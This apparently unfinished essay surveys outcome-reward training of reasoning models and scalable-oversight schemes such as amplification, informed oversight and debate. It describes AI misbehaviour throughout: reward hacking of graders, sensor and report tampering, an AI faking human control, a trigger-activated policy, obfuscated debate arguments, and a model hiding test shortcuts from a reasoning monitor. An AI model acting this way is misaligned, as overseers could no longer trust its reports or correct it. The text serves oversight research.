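R1-Zero's solutions grew longer during training, and it increasingly checked its work, went back and tried other approaches. In one solution, it wrote "Wait, wait" partway through a calculation, described an "aha moment" and started again. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports that a set of ten words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and became common only after step 8,000. Part of that late increase may have occurred because DeepSeek doubled the maximum solution length at step 8,200,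 which gave the model more room to reconsider its work.

These habits probably came from the base model's training data, which included a great deal of mathematical reasoning and web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. To test whether such answers were necessary, DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After about 10,000 updates, it solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME questions, compared with 7.9% for the version its makers had trained to follow instructions. This is good evidence that a model can learn to reason at length without copying another reasoning model, though Qwen2-Math-7B could still have learned to check its work from human writing. DeepSeek's own early attempts with small models failed because their longer solutions became repetitive and were no more accurate. Rewards for results seem to work only when the base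 model can already do something useful.

### Failed attempts to reward steps and to search

DeepSeek also tried training a model to grade individual steps of reasoning. The supplement lists three problems with this approach. Steps were hard to define. They were also hard to check, because automatic grading was unreliable and human grading was too slow. Finally, the model being trained learned to exploit the grader, a problem known as reward hacking. A grader could still help choose among finished solutions, but DeepSeek decided that the benefit in large-scale training didn't justify the extra computation.

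Reasoning models also revise what they write. A model may correct a wrong step a page later, which makes it hard to predict from a partial solution whether the answer will be right.

DeepSeek then tried a method closer to AlphaGo's. The model divided its solutions into parts, and a tree search guided by a value model looked for good continuations. DeepSeek trained both models on the results. But text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and when DeepSeek limited how many the search could try, the search sometimes got stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model also never became accurate enough to drive repeated improvement.

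This is a warning for iterated amplification, which relies on a similar loop of search and distillation. But these are early failures at one company, DeepSeek, which says they don't show that the methods can't work. They also didn't come from a controlled comparison of rewards for steps and rewards for results.

### The price of readable reasoning

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of a solution. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. During reinforcement learning, it added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the intended language.

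DeepSeek trained a smaller model with and without the reward for keeping reasoning in one language. The two versions did about equally well in mathematics, and the version with the reward was slightly worse at programming. If this result holds for larger models, keeping reasoning in one language reduces performance only slightly.

The scores of the full-sized models are more mixed. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 77.9% for R1-Zero to 59.0% after the first stage of R1's training, then recovered to 79.8% in the finished model. R1 was much better than R1-Zero at programming, but on the 2024 Chinese national high-school olympiad it scored 78.8%, well below R1-Zero's 88.1%. R1's training differed from R1-Zero's in many ways, so the language reward may not have caused this drop, but the small experiment doesn't rule out a larger loss of accuracy on hard problems.

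### Do the rewards create new abilities?

To separate new abilities from better use of old ones, researchers let a model try a problem many times. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. The following invented example has two problems:

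| Model | Chance per attempt, problem A | Chance per attempt, problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training makes this model far better with a single attempt but worse with 256 attempts, because it no longer solves problem B.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in real models. It compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained with rewards for correct final answers, using several mathematics tests, and made similar comparisons for programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base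 model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

A model can reach a correct number through bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 grade-school problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. They found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. They also found that a base model can learn to solve more problems through distillation, which means training on solutions written by a stronger reasoning model. Training can therefore raise pass@256, although the rewards they studied didn't.

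They concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. Part of their evidence is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

Here x is the problem, and the y's are the T tokens (words or pieces of words) of the solution. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, so the base model was already likely to write similar text.

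This evidence is weaker than the pass@k results because it covers only two problems and because an average over a long solution can hide a few decisive choices. Suppose a base model gives a probability of 0.9 to each of 960 tokens and 0.05 to each of another 40. The perplexity is only about 1.25, but the chance that the base model makes all 40 unlikely choices is about 1 in 10<sup>52</sup>. Other choices might lead to the same answer, but low perplexity alone doesn't show that the base model would ever reach that answer.

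### Problems the base model never solved

The best-known reply is *ProRL*, by Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), who trained a model for much longer. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) say this expanded what the model could solve on tasks where the base model did poorly, particularly puzzles about letters arranged in two dimensions. They point out that such training mixes many kinds of problems, which makes it hard to tell why the model improved.

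Sun and colleagues therefore designed a cleaner test based on an old computer game about building factories that sort robots by colored markings. They invented a programming language for the game that no model could have seen. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each.

Ordinary training also failed, because if all 16 attempts at a puzzle earn 0, their average is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing. Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program for the fraction of test cases it passed. This gave the model something to learn from, but progress stopped after about 100 steps, with almost no fully correct programs. Finally, they used the partial reward only as a warm-up, then went back to rewarding complete success. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of the programs were fully correct. The success rate then climbed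 suddenly to nearly 100%, including on puzzles outside the training set.

This is strong evidence against the claim that rewards for results can never take a model beyond what its base model could do. The partial reward still depends only on what the finished program does, so nobody had to approve its steps. But in related experiments on simulating bouncing balls, the trained models handled harder versions of familiar problems and some new combinations of skills, and usually failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution. The experiments are therefore better evidence that models can extend and combine methods than that they can invent new ones.

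*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) brings the two sides closer by arguing that training makes the model better at simple sub-tasks it can already do, which it then combines into solutions the base model lacked. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model will solve the problem about 12% of the time. By the pass@256 measure, it has gained a new ability, although the base model could already do every step.

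### The evidence from 2026

More recent experiments mostly confirm that ordinary training on final answers does little for pass@256, but they also show that it does more than increase reliability. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three mathematics tests. Ordinary training changed the average pass@256 by −0.5 percentage points. They then tried a different procedure with three rounds. In each round, they found problems that the model could barely solve or just failed to solve in 256 attempts, showed it a stronger model's solutions to 20 of them, and then trained it with ordinary rewards for right answers. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models.

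The improvement depended on the stronger model, so it isn't evidence of what rewards can do alone. It may be encouraging for amplification, since an overseer with AI assistants could perhaps supply a few such solutions too. But even this kind of help may not be enough for some problems. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports that models fail to learn some problems even when they produce correct solutions and get rewarded for them.

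If training only made likely solutions more likely, developers could get the same benefit without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, drew solutions from a base model with probabilities proportional to p<sup>α</sup>, where p is a solution's original probability. With α = 4, a solution that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. They reported results about as good as those of reinforcement learning, and sometimes better. But Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, later trained models to match these new probabilities directly and found only noisy gains, limited to certain models and tasks.

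*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared several explanations on the same 4-billion-parameter model. Training on final answers had raised the model's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Karan and Du's method gave no consistent improvement on these problems. Zhang and colleagues then built a hybrid that runs the base and trained models together. The base model writes each token unless the two models favor different ones, in which case the hybrid uses the trained model's choice. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but the hybrid reached 18.4% accuracy, achieving about nine tenths of the full gain.

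Some of these choices are trivial. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model does, produced about a third of the gain. But adding the trained model's other habits by rule hurt performance. When Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" at fixed places, accuracy fell to 4.5%. They also found that, in solutions to problems where the hybrid had succeeded and the base model had failed 16 times, about three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. Only about 3% were words such as "Alright" and "Wait" or the start of a word such as "Recheck". The trained model seems to have learned when a different choice would help, and nobody has reduced this to a simple rule.

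The hybrid also did well with many attempts:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| Trained on final answers | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

The trained model's lead over the base model disappears by 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would expect. The hybrid's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. The hybrid's results show that pass@k can underestimate what a model has learned, because training may add useful choices while also making the model's solutions too similar to one another. Zhang and colleagues caution that these results don't prove the trained model found reasoning that the base model could never produce.

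The evidence suggests that, for models of this size, ordinary training on final answers mainly improves how they choose and combine steps they can already take. It can do more than this if developers find a reward that gives credit for partial success. These studies don't show whether the same is true of leading developers' largest models, which may have had much more of this training.

### What this means for an overseer

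If training mostly selects among familiar steps, an overseer might be able to approve each step, because each resembles something a person could have written. Amplification could then search for the same solutions by producing many attempts and checking them. The rarer correct attempts are, the more the overseer has to check. If one attempt in 256 is correct, the overseer will have to examine about 256 on average to find one. This takes almost no time for a program that compares final answers, but much longer for a person who has to read the reasoning.

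It is also easier to see that a step is correct than that it is the best one to take. Most of the replacements that Zhang and colleagues examined would look unremarkable, so an overseer who saw both versions of a sentence would often have no reason to prefer the one that leads to the right answer. Rewarding every correct step equally would then lose much of the benefit, even though the overseer could endorse everything the trained model writes. To keep the benefit, the overseer would need to predict which steps are useful, perhaps with a learned value function that nobody can read.

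The gap is larger if training finds new strategies. An overseer who doesn't know a strategy can't reward the first steps towards it, except by luck. The factory puzzles are a mild case, since an overseer could have noticed that some failed programs passed more tests than others. A finished program is also easier to examine than a Go player's intuition, because people can read and run it. A strategy that shows no sign of progress until it succeeds would be much harder to approve in advance, but it would also be hard to find by training on final answers.

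### Whether the reasoning stays readable and faithful

An overseer who relies on a model's written reasoning needs it to be readable and faithful to how the model reached its answer. A model can write a clear argument that had no effect on its answer, or depend on notes that nobody else understands.

Training on final answers doesn't directly reward readable or faithful reasoning, and DeepSeek's experiment with the language reward shows that readability can decline. The smaller model mixed languages more and more as training continued without that reward, but language mixing stayed under control when the reward was included. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) found a smaller effect in a different experiment. Training only for correct answers lowered a model's readability score by 2.1 points, while training only for faithfulness raised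 it by 1.5. Another AI model gave these scores, so they may not match what people find readable.

The evidence on faithfulness conflicts. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests whether another model can work out the answer from the reasoning alone, and whether the reasoning affects the answer. It concludes that rewards for results alone do not ensure either. A survey of earlier research in *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, citing a finding that after training for reasoning, models' answers are less likely to follow a mistake that researchers have inserted into the written steps. The models might be ignoring what they have written, but a model that has learned to check its work should also notice and correct the mistake.

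*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found contrary evidence. It tested 16 leading models on judging the tone of short texts and on grade-school mathematics. In most general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the written steps were necessary for the answer. Two models trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, depended on their steps much more. But when judging tone, xAI's Grok-4 depended on its steps less with its reasoning mode on than with it off. xAI hasn't disclosed how it trained that mode, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The tasks were also easy enough that many models could answer without any written reasoning, whereas monitoring matters most on hard tasks, where a model has to write its reasoning down.

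Developers can also train a model's reasoning to look better than it is. The first stage of R1's training taught it to write in a conversational style, which made its reasoning easier to read than R1-Zero's. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward later scored only the final summary, partly to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but its harmlessness reward scored the reasoning too. The absence of harmful intentions from R1's reasoning is therefore weaker evidence that the model has none.

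Rewards for readable text also can't help if a model does its reasoning without writing it down. Safety researchers have this concern about OpenAI's Astra model.

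## Recognizing a good result or understanding the strategy

An overseer who can't follow a model's reasoning can still look at what the model produced. In amplification, training rewards only what the overseer judges to be good, so how the overseer judges affects how capable the system can become. An overseer who only needs to see a good result can approve almost anything that outcome-based training would find, but one who must also understand why a strategy works will reject many useful strategies, at least until someone explains them.

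### Results that only look good

When Christiano described his benchmark AI in 2018, he expected that people would soon be unable to understand why it took many of its individual actions. They could then judge a plan only by whether its consequences looked good in the predicted observations, such as camera images, reports and measurements. Observations show a small part of the world, and he argued that a powerful search would find plans that make this part look good without being good.

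Such plans are often easier to carry out because there are far fewer limits on what a sensor can show than on what can happen in the world. To cut a factory's accident rate to zero, an AI might have to redesign the whole production line, but if it controls the accident reports, it only has to change a number.

More search makes the problem worse. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 tampers with the sensors, and that every such plan scores higher than any honest one. A search through ten plans has about a 0.1% chance of including a tampering plan and therefore selecting one. With 100,000 plans, the chance is more than 99.99%.

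People could reject these plans if they understood every action, but Christiano thought that understanding every action was hopeless for complicated plans, even if the AI were no more intelligent than a person. The AI could cooperate with an outside attacker who later corrupts a sensor, or it could copy itself to another server to arrange the attack. Obvious tampering would get a low score, so searching for high scores also favors tampering that people won't notice.

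Christiano considered rewarding an AI either for keeping people in control or for producing good outcomes. Keeping people in control would let them correct other mistakes later. But people can only tell whether they seem to be in control, and an AI could give them that impression while keeping the real control for itself. They could test their control by giving an order and checking whether they get what they want, but then they have to judge whether the outcome is good. Scoring outcomes directly means judging the state of the whole world, perhaps far in the future and in circumstances nobody has experienced.

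This is a strong argument against judging by appearances when an AI can plan far ahead and influence the evidence people see. It doesn't apply to AlphaGo Zero, because no move could change how the program counted the score. Most real tasks fall between these cases, and the danger depends on how easily the AI can affect the measurements.

### X and only X

Judging by results can also fail when every measurement is accurate, as with the Rubik's Cube program that secretly sends phone signals. Yudkowsky calls this the "X-and-only-X" problem.

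The developers could add a test for radio signals, but only if someone had thought of that possibility. They can easily write a score for X, but a score for "X and nothing else" would have to cover every possible side effect. Having people inspect the output rules out only the harms they can detect.

Yudkowsky also thought the problem would give careless developers an advantage. They could start training as soon as they had a test for X, while a careful team would first have to solve new problems. He thought it extremely plausible that such difficulties would together add two years to a project.

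Christiano replied that reinforcement learning does optimize the agent only for X, but can produce an agent that also aims for Y and chooses actions that serve both. An agent that chooses an action partly to serve Y must contain some information about Y. If the overseer can obtain that information, it can penalize the action even though the action passes every test for X.

### Informed oversight

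Christiano calls this informed oversight. The overseer is more capable than the agent and can also find out what is happening inside it. For example, the agent might share its parameters with a second model trained to explain its actions.

His standard illustration is an AI that writes fiction. The AI might copy most of a story from an obscure book. The overseer can't search every book, so the story looks original and earns a high reward. Suppose a story the AI wrote itself is worth 6. The copied story is worth 0, but would be worth 9 if it were original. An overseer who sees a 5% chance of plagiarism will value the copied story at 0.95 × 9 = 8.55 and prefer it, while an overseer who knows what the AI knows will value it at 0.

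A short derivation shows what the overseer needs. Write U(a) for the true value of an action a, and 𝔼ᴼ for the overseer's expectations. The overseer rewards each action with its expected value:

r(a) = 𝔼ᴼ[U(a)]

Assume that training succeeds and the agent always chooses the action with the higher reward. If it chooses a₁ over a₂, then

𝔼ᴼ[U(a₁)] ≥ 𝔼ᴼ[U(a₂)]

So far, this shows only that the overseer considers a₁ at least as good. An outside evaluator who also knew the agent's beliefs might disagree, as in the plagiarism case. Ascription universality rules this out, because it requires that

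𝔼[U(a) | beliefs of the overseer and the agent] = 𝔼ᴼ[U(a)]

The evaluator then also expects a₁ to be at least as good as a₂. This means that the agent has no information that would change the verdict. But a₁ may still be worse, since both the overseer and the agent may be wrong.

To meet this standard, the overseer has to know what the agent knows about the strategy's consequences, but it doesn't have to be able to invent the strategy or repeat the agent's reasoning. An overseer of AlphaGo could have approved move 37 based on what the program's evaluations implied about the chance of winning, if the overseer had good reason to trust those evaluations.

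This standard is still demanding. An AI that defends a computer network, another of Christiano's examples, may have learned facts from its training data that an overseer can't extract as effectively, even with access to the same data. The overseer also can't reject every action it doesn't understand because, as one participant in the discussion of the proposal pointed out, any action has some consequences that the overseer understands and many that it doesn't.

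The derivation also assumes that the agent keeps choosing highly rewarded actions after training ends. Suppose a policy behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes that is extremely hard to factor, and then turns against its users. During training, the agent may have no plan to do this, so an overseer who knows everything the agent knows could still miss the danger. Christiano wants a separate search for situations that would trigger bad behavior. The search could use a description of a world in which the agent sees the factors, without anyone calculating them. It would have to exclude descriptions such as "the agent has just killed everyone", because no agent could behave acceptably in a situation defined that way.

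### Proofs that nobody has to understand

Mathematics has a better way to judge results. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Roughly, it says that when waves come together and focus, very strong focusing can last only a short time, so at a typical moment the wave is much less concentrated than in the worst case. Mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019. The new proof covers every dimension and relies on an auxiliary equation that the model devised.

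The models found the proof on October 18, and by the next day OpenAI had a version in Lean, a language for proofs that software can check. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) calls this and two other new results "raw research data" and says the company asked outside experts to organize groups to understand them. People can therefore accept the theorem before anyone understands why the proof works.

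Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) explains that a formal proof breaks every line of an argument into steps so basic that a computer can verify each one. The checker doesn't need mathematical expertise, and a persuasive but mistaken argument won't pass. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. Anyone can understand that result, but very few people could have checked the proof, which had problems and grew to more than 500 pages when corrected. A formal version passed the check in November 2026.

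Mathematicians relied on theorems that nobody fully understood long before AI could prove theorems. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large class of symmetries, takes up tens of thousands of pages. The company Axiom Math formalized the proof in 2026 and reported 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. Before then, mathematicians depended on one another's judgement of different parts of it, much as people in a tree of questions would.

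Proof checking also avoids the X-and-only-X problem, as long as people only want to know whether the theorem is true. Any valid proof establishes that, no matter how strange its strategy is or what the model was aiming at. The overseer still needs good grounds for endorsing a proof, but these can be reasons to trust the checking software, and those reasons stay the same however difficult the proofs become.

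People still have to check that the formal statement is the one they meant. If someone formalizes Helfgott's theorem but accidentally counts 1 as a prime, the software might accept a valid proof of an easier theorem. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined the 372 results that OpenAI released on October 6. It reported that 42% had complete Lean certificates, but that four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Comparing the two statements is usually far easier than understanding the proof, but it can go wrong. According to Quanta Magazine, Meta's attempt earlier in the year to formalize 26 textbooks was full of errors.

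### What people lose by not understanding

Mathematicians want more from a proof than to know that the theorem is true. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses the October 6 release. He has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 papers could use them to do many other things, some of them practical. He sees this as one more reason to keep human understanding at the center of mathematics, unless people are happy to let AI understand and apply the ideas for them.

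The Association for Human Mathematics went much further. It condemned the release and complained that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson compares this complaint to the mathematician G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had told him to prove all those strange identities. He stresses that the association doesn't represent mathematicians in general.

Leech and colleagues note that the release included the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of its proofs. This doesn't weaken the case for accepting the results, but it makes the model's methods harder to learn.

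Proof checking removes one disadvantage of amplification. An overseer can accept a formal proof as a step in a larger argument without following it, so amplification can still use theorems that a model found by unfamiliar methods. But checking a proof doesn't show which theorem would help with a problem, and an overseer who doesn't understand the ideas behind a theorem may not see where else they apply.

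### Tests and hidden shortcuts

Developers usually test software rather than prove it correct. A program with a bug that affects one input in 1,000 will pass 100 random tests about 90% of the time. Training a model on test results makes the tests less reliable, because it also rewards programs that handle only the tested inputs.

Developers can sometimes prove that a program gives the right output for every possible input. This is much better than testing, but it covers only the properties they have written down. A proof that a program solves every Rubik's Cube would not show whether the program also sends phone signals. People need to know only that a theorem is true, but a program acts on the world, so they also need to know that it does nothing besides its task.

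Developers can look for shortcuts in a model's written reasoning, but penalizing the ones they find there can lead the model to take others without mentioning them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

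An example with invented rewards shows why this can happen. Suppose the model earns 1 for a result that passes the tests and loses 1 if it mentions taking a shortcut. Honest work passes 40% of the time, and a shortcut always passes. Honest work then earns 0.4 on average, an admitted shortcut earns 0, and an unmentioned shortcut earns 1. The penalty makes honest work more rewarding than an admitted shortcut, but an unmentioned shortcut still earns the most.

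A developer who counted only the shortcuts in the text would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. Google cited the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning. The episode is good evidence that an overseer can't make a model's conduct trustworthy just by rewarding reasoning that looks trustworthy, but it is weaker evidence against informed oversight, which would also give the overseer access to what the model leaves out.

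### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Overseers might do better if a second AI looked for problems. In a scheme called debate, two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judge decides who is right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that a particular function returns a wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, and the second objects to the step that calls a library. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is installed, which the judge can check without reading the rest of the code.

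This works if the critic can find the weak point. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about physics questions, such as one about icebergs. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call these obfuscated arguments.

To build an obfuscated argument, the dishonest debater chooses a relevant subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. They argue that this subclaim supports the answer, then do the same with more subclaims. If the answer is wrong, the chance that ten independent subclaims are all true is only about 1 in 1,000, so at least one is almost certainly false, but even the dishonest debater doesn't know which one.

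Barnes and Christiano use the number RSA-2048 to illustrate the problem. Fast tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors, so an honest debater can prove that RSA-2048 has smaller prime factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but anyone who could reliably identify the false one could also factor RSA-2048. The dishonest debater can then split each range again, with the same result.

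If the judge checks steps at random, almost every step it checks will be correct. In an argument with 1,000 steps and one error, checking ten different steps finds the error only 1% of the time. The judge would have to check 900 steps to have a 90% chance of finding it.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring example would defeat a debate in practice, because the honest debater could explain why finding factors is harder than finding errors in the other proof. Honest and dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell apart. The honest ones also became long and depended on many steps. In one comparison, the debaters had written about 30 steps before they had expanded half of the argument, and judges would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a single step to favor the right side.

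A critic could also say that a sound argument probably has a mistake in it somewhere. A judge who always believes this will reject many true conclusions, and one who never believes it will accept false ones. Barnes and Christiano concluded that obfuscated arguments might be an important quantitative limit on debate and amplification. Before these experiments, they had hoped debaters could show that an enormous argument was sound by examining small parts of it. Afterwards, they thought an overseer might be able to trust an argument only if it was small compared with the computation used in training, or if it would take many errors to overturn it.

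They believe many important decisions have no argument of either kind. An expert can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer without being able to write down steps a layperson could verify. The overseer then has to rely on the expert's learned heuristics and faces all the difficulties of a track record that covers only checkable cases.

This limit applies when people have to judge the steps and can look at only a few. A formal proof is not subject to it, even though a single wrong step can invalidate the proof, because software can easily check every step.

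### A critic who doesn't have to find the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a form of debate in which the critic only has to estimate how likely each part is to be right. One AI, the prover, defends an answer, and another, the estimator, questions it:

1. The prover splits a claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
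4. They repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

In each round, the prover gains if the estimator's new probabilities have moved from its previous estimate in the direction the prover predicted, and loses if they have moved the other way. In the last round, the person's judgement replaces the new probabilities. The estimator's reward is the negative of the prover's.

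Suppose a claim depends on ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither AI can tell which. The estimator can answer that the main claim is false and that each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true. These answers are consistent if exactly one subclaim is false. The prover now picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low. If a person then judges it, the prover gains 0.1 when it is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average, the prover gets

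0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

so obfuscation earns nothing. If all ten subclaims were true and the estimator gave the same answers, an honest prover would gain 0.1 every time.

In programming, a prover who submits one large, tangled function may not know where its bugs are. The estimator can give low probabilities that the parts work without finding the bugs. To win, the prover has to supply enough good tests that the program probably works even if some of the tests are weak evidence.

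An honest prover's small gains must outweigh what a dishonest estimator can win in earlier rounds, so the stakes increase as the debate goes on. How fast they must increase depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a way of splitting a claim ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

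Their example is the claim that most studies find a drug effective. Suppose 400 of 600 studies do. The claim fails if at least 100 of those 400 are wrong. If exactly 100 are wrong, chosen at random, each favorable study has a 1/4 chance of being wrong but the claim is always false, so ρ is 4. If a claim needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each can be enough to make the claim certainly false.

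With d levels of subclaims, an honest prover can expect a reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. For five levels, that is 1/4,096 if ρ is 4 and one in a million if ρ is 10. The estimator has to keep a dishonest prover's unearned gains well below this amount. The bound on the computation it needs grows with the square of the precision, so the bound is about 60,000 times larger when ρ is 10 than when ρ is 4, other things being equal. The method therefore saves nothing over checking the whole argument when a conclusion needs every subclaim to be true.

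The bound also contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The estimator's effort is comparable to the prover's only if each claim splits into very few parts. The bound is a theoretical upper limit, and a trained estimator might need much less, but it doesn't yet show that the method would be competitive.

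Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a dishonest prover can't gain on average, even when its argument is unstable. But a true conclusion also loses if every efficient argument for it is unstable. The method therefore protects against obfuscated arguments but may give up some of the capabilities that an outcome-based system would keep. An early version of the main theorem contained an error, which three of the researchers corrected by changing the definition of stability.

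Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter account of the method, Beth Barnes praised the technical work but said that it doesn't solve her original examples. She said a judge could always have stayed safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and the difficult part was accepting the honest ones. She acknowledged that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used poor tactics, and might have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence.

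The main way to make an argument stable is to support it with independent evidence. Like the repeated checks in Filtered-HCH, additional evidence helps much less if the errors have a common cause. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* points out that the proof assumes independence but the debate cannot verify it. Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledge this gap and ask whether a human judge could tell if three pieces of evidence are independent.

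A reader asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving answered that the two must have similar abilities, and that the estimator should have access to the prover's thoughts or to the information the prover uses. He expects a stronger or very different prover to find arguments that the estimator can't defend against. The estimator therefore has to know what the prover knows, and informed oversight places the same condition on the overseer.

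## What rewarding only endorsed steps costs

Rewarding only endorsed steps can make training slower and more laborious, or it can produce a weaker system. Researchers have measured both effects, mostly on small tasks where they already knew the right answers.

### Amplification without an answer key

In the 2018 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, the splitting algorithm needed only slightly more training than learning from true answers did, and about twice the computation. It received correct answers only to the simplest questions, such as where one application of the shuffling rule σ sends an item. For harder questions, it had to rely on the model.

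The simplest questions were enough to work out two or three applications of σ. Once the model had learned those, the algorithm could use it to work out four to seven applications, then eight to 15, and so on, up to 63. Errors can build up because each new answer depends on two earlier ones. If distillation introduced errors in 1% of answers at each of the five levels, and nothing corrected them, about 27% of the answers at the last level would be wrong. Accuracy fell slightly from each level to the next, but the model still learned the whole task. The training program started with rules for eight items and moved to harder ones only when the model could predict at least 85% of its target answers.

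In another task, the model had to find the shortest route between two points in a 64-point network. The splitting algorithm queried the model for the first point to visit, then got an alternative by querying it again or picking a random neighbor. If both were possible moves, it queried the model for each one's distance from the destination and kept the closer one. The model's first suggestions were guesses, but each comparison produced a slightly better answer for it to learn from. This is a small working example of Christiano's claim that amplification can search for good ideas much as reinforcement learning does.

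The computation doubled because producing the target answers took about as long as training on them. Each answer took three to ten calls to the models, and the program trained on it about ten times. A second machine produced the answers in parallel, so the total training time stayed the same.

This small overhead depends on a splitting algorithm that never made a mistake, whereas people would. The researchers also expect realistic tasks to need far more examples of how to split a question. The experiments compared amplification only with supervised learning, so they don't show how it would do against a system that can find its own strategies.

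### Grading steps in mathematics

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compares rewarding steps with rewarding results more directly, by training language models on grade-school math problems. Feedback on final answers alone produced about as many right answers as feedback on steps, with less labeling. But getting sound reasoning as well required either feedback on steps or a reward model that had learned to imitate it. In the best results, the share of right answers with faulty reasoning fell from 14.0% to 3.4%.

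*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found that grading steps also improved accuracy on harder problems. Models were trained to choose the best of 1,860 attempted solutions to each problem. A model trained on people's judgements of individual steps chose a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for one trained on final answers. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that matching this improvement, about 8% in relative terms, would take roughly eight times as much training computation.

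In these studies, endorsing steps took labor but did not reduce accuracy, which makes sense because a competent person can judge every step of a school mathematics problem. Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 judgements of steps, and they used their grader models only to choose among finished solutions. Training a model to earn a grader's approval is harder, and DeepSeek gave up on it partly because its model learned to exploit the grader.

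### How much information a final result contains

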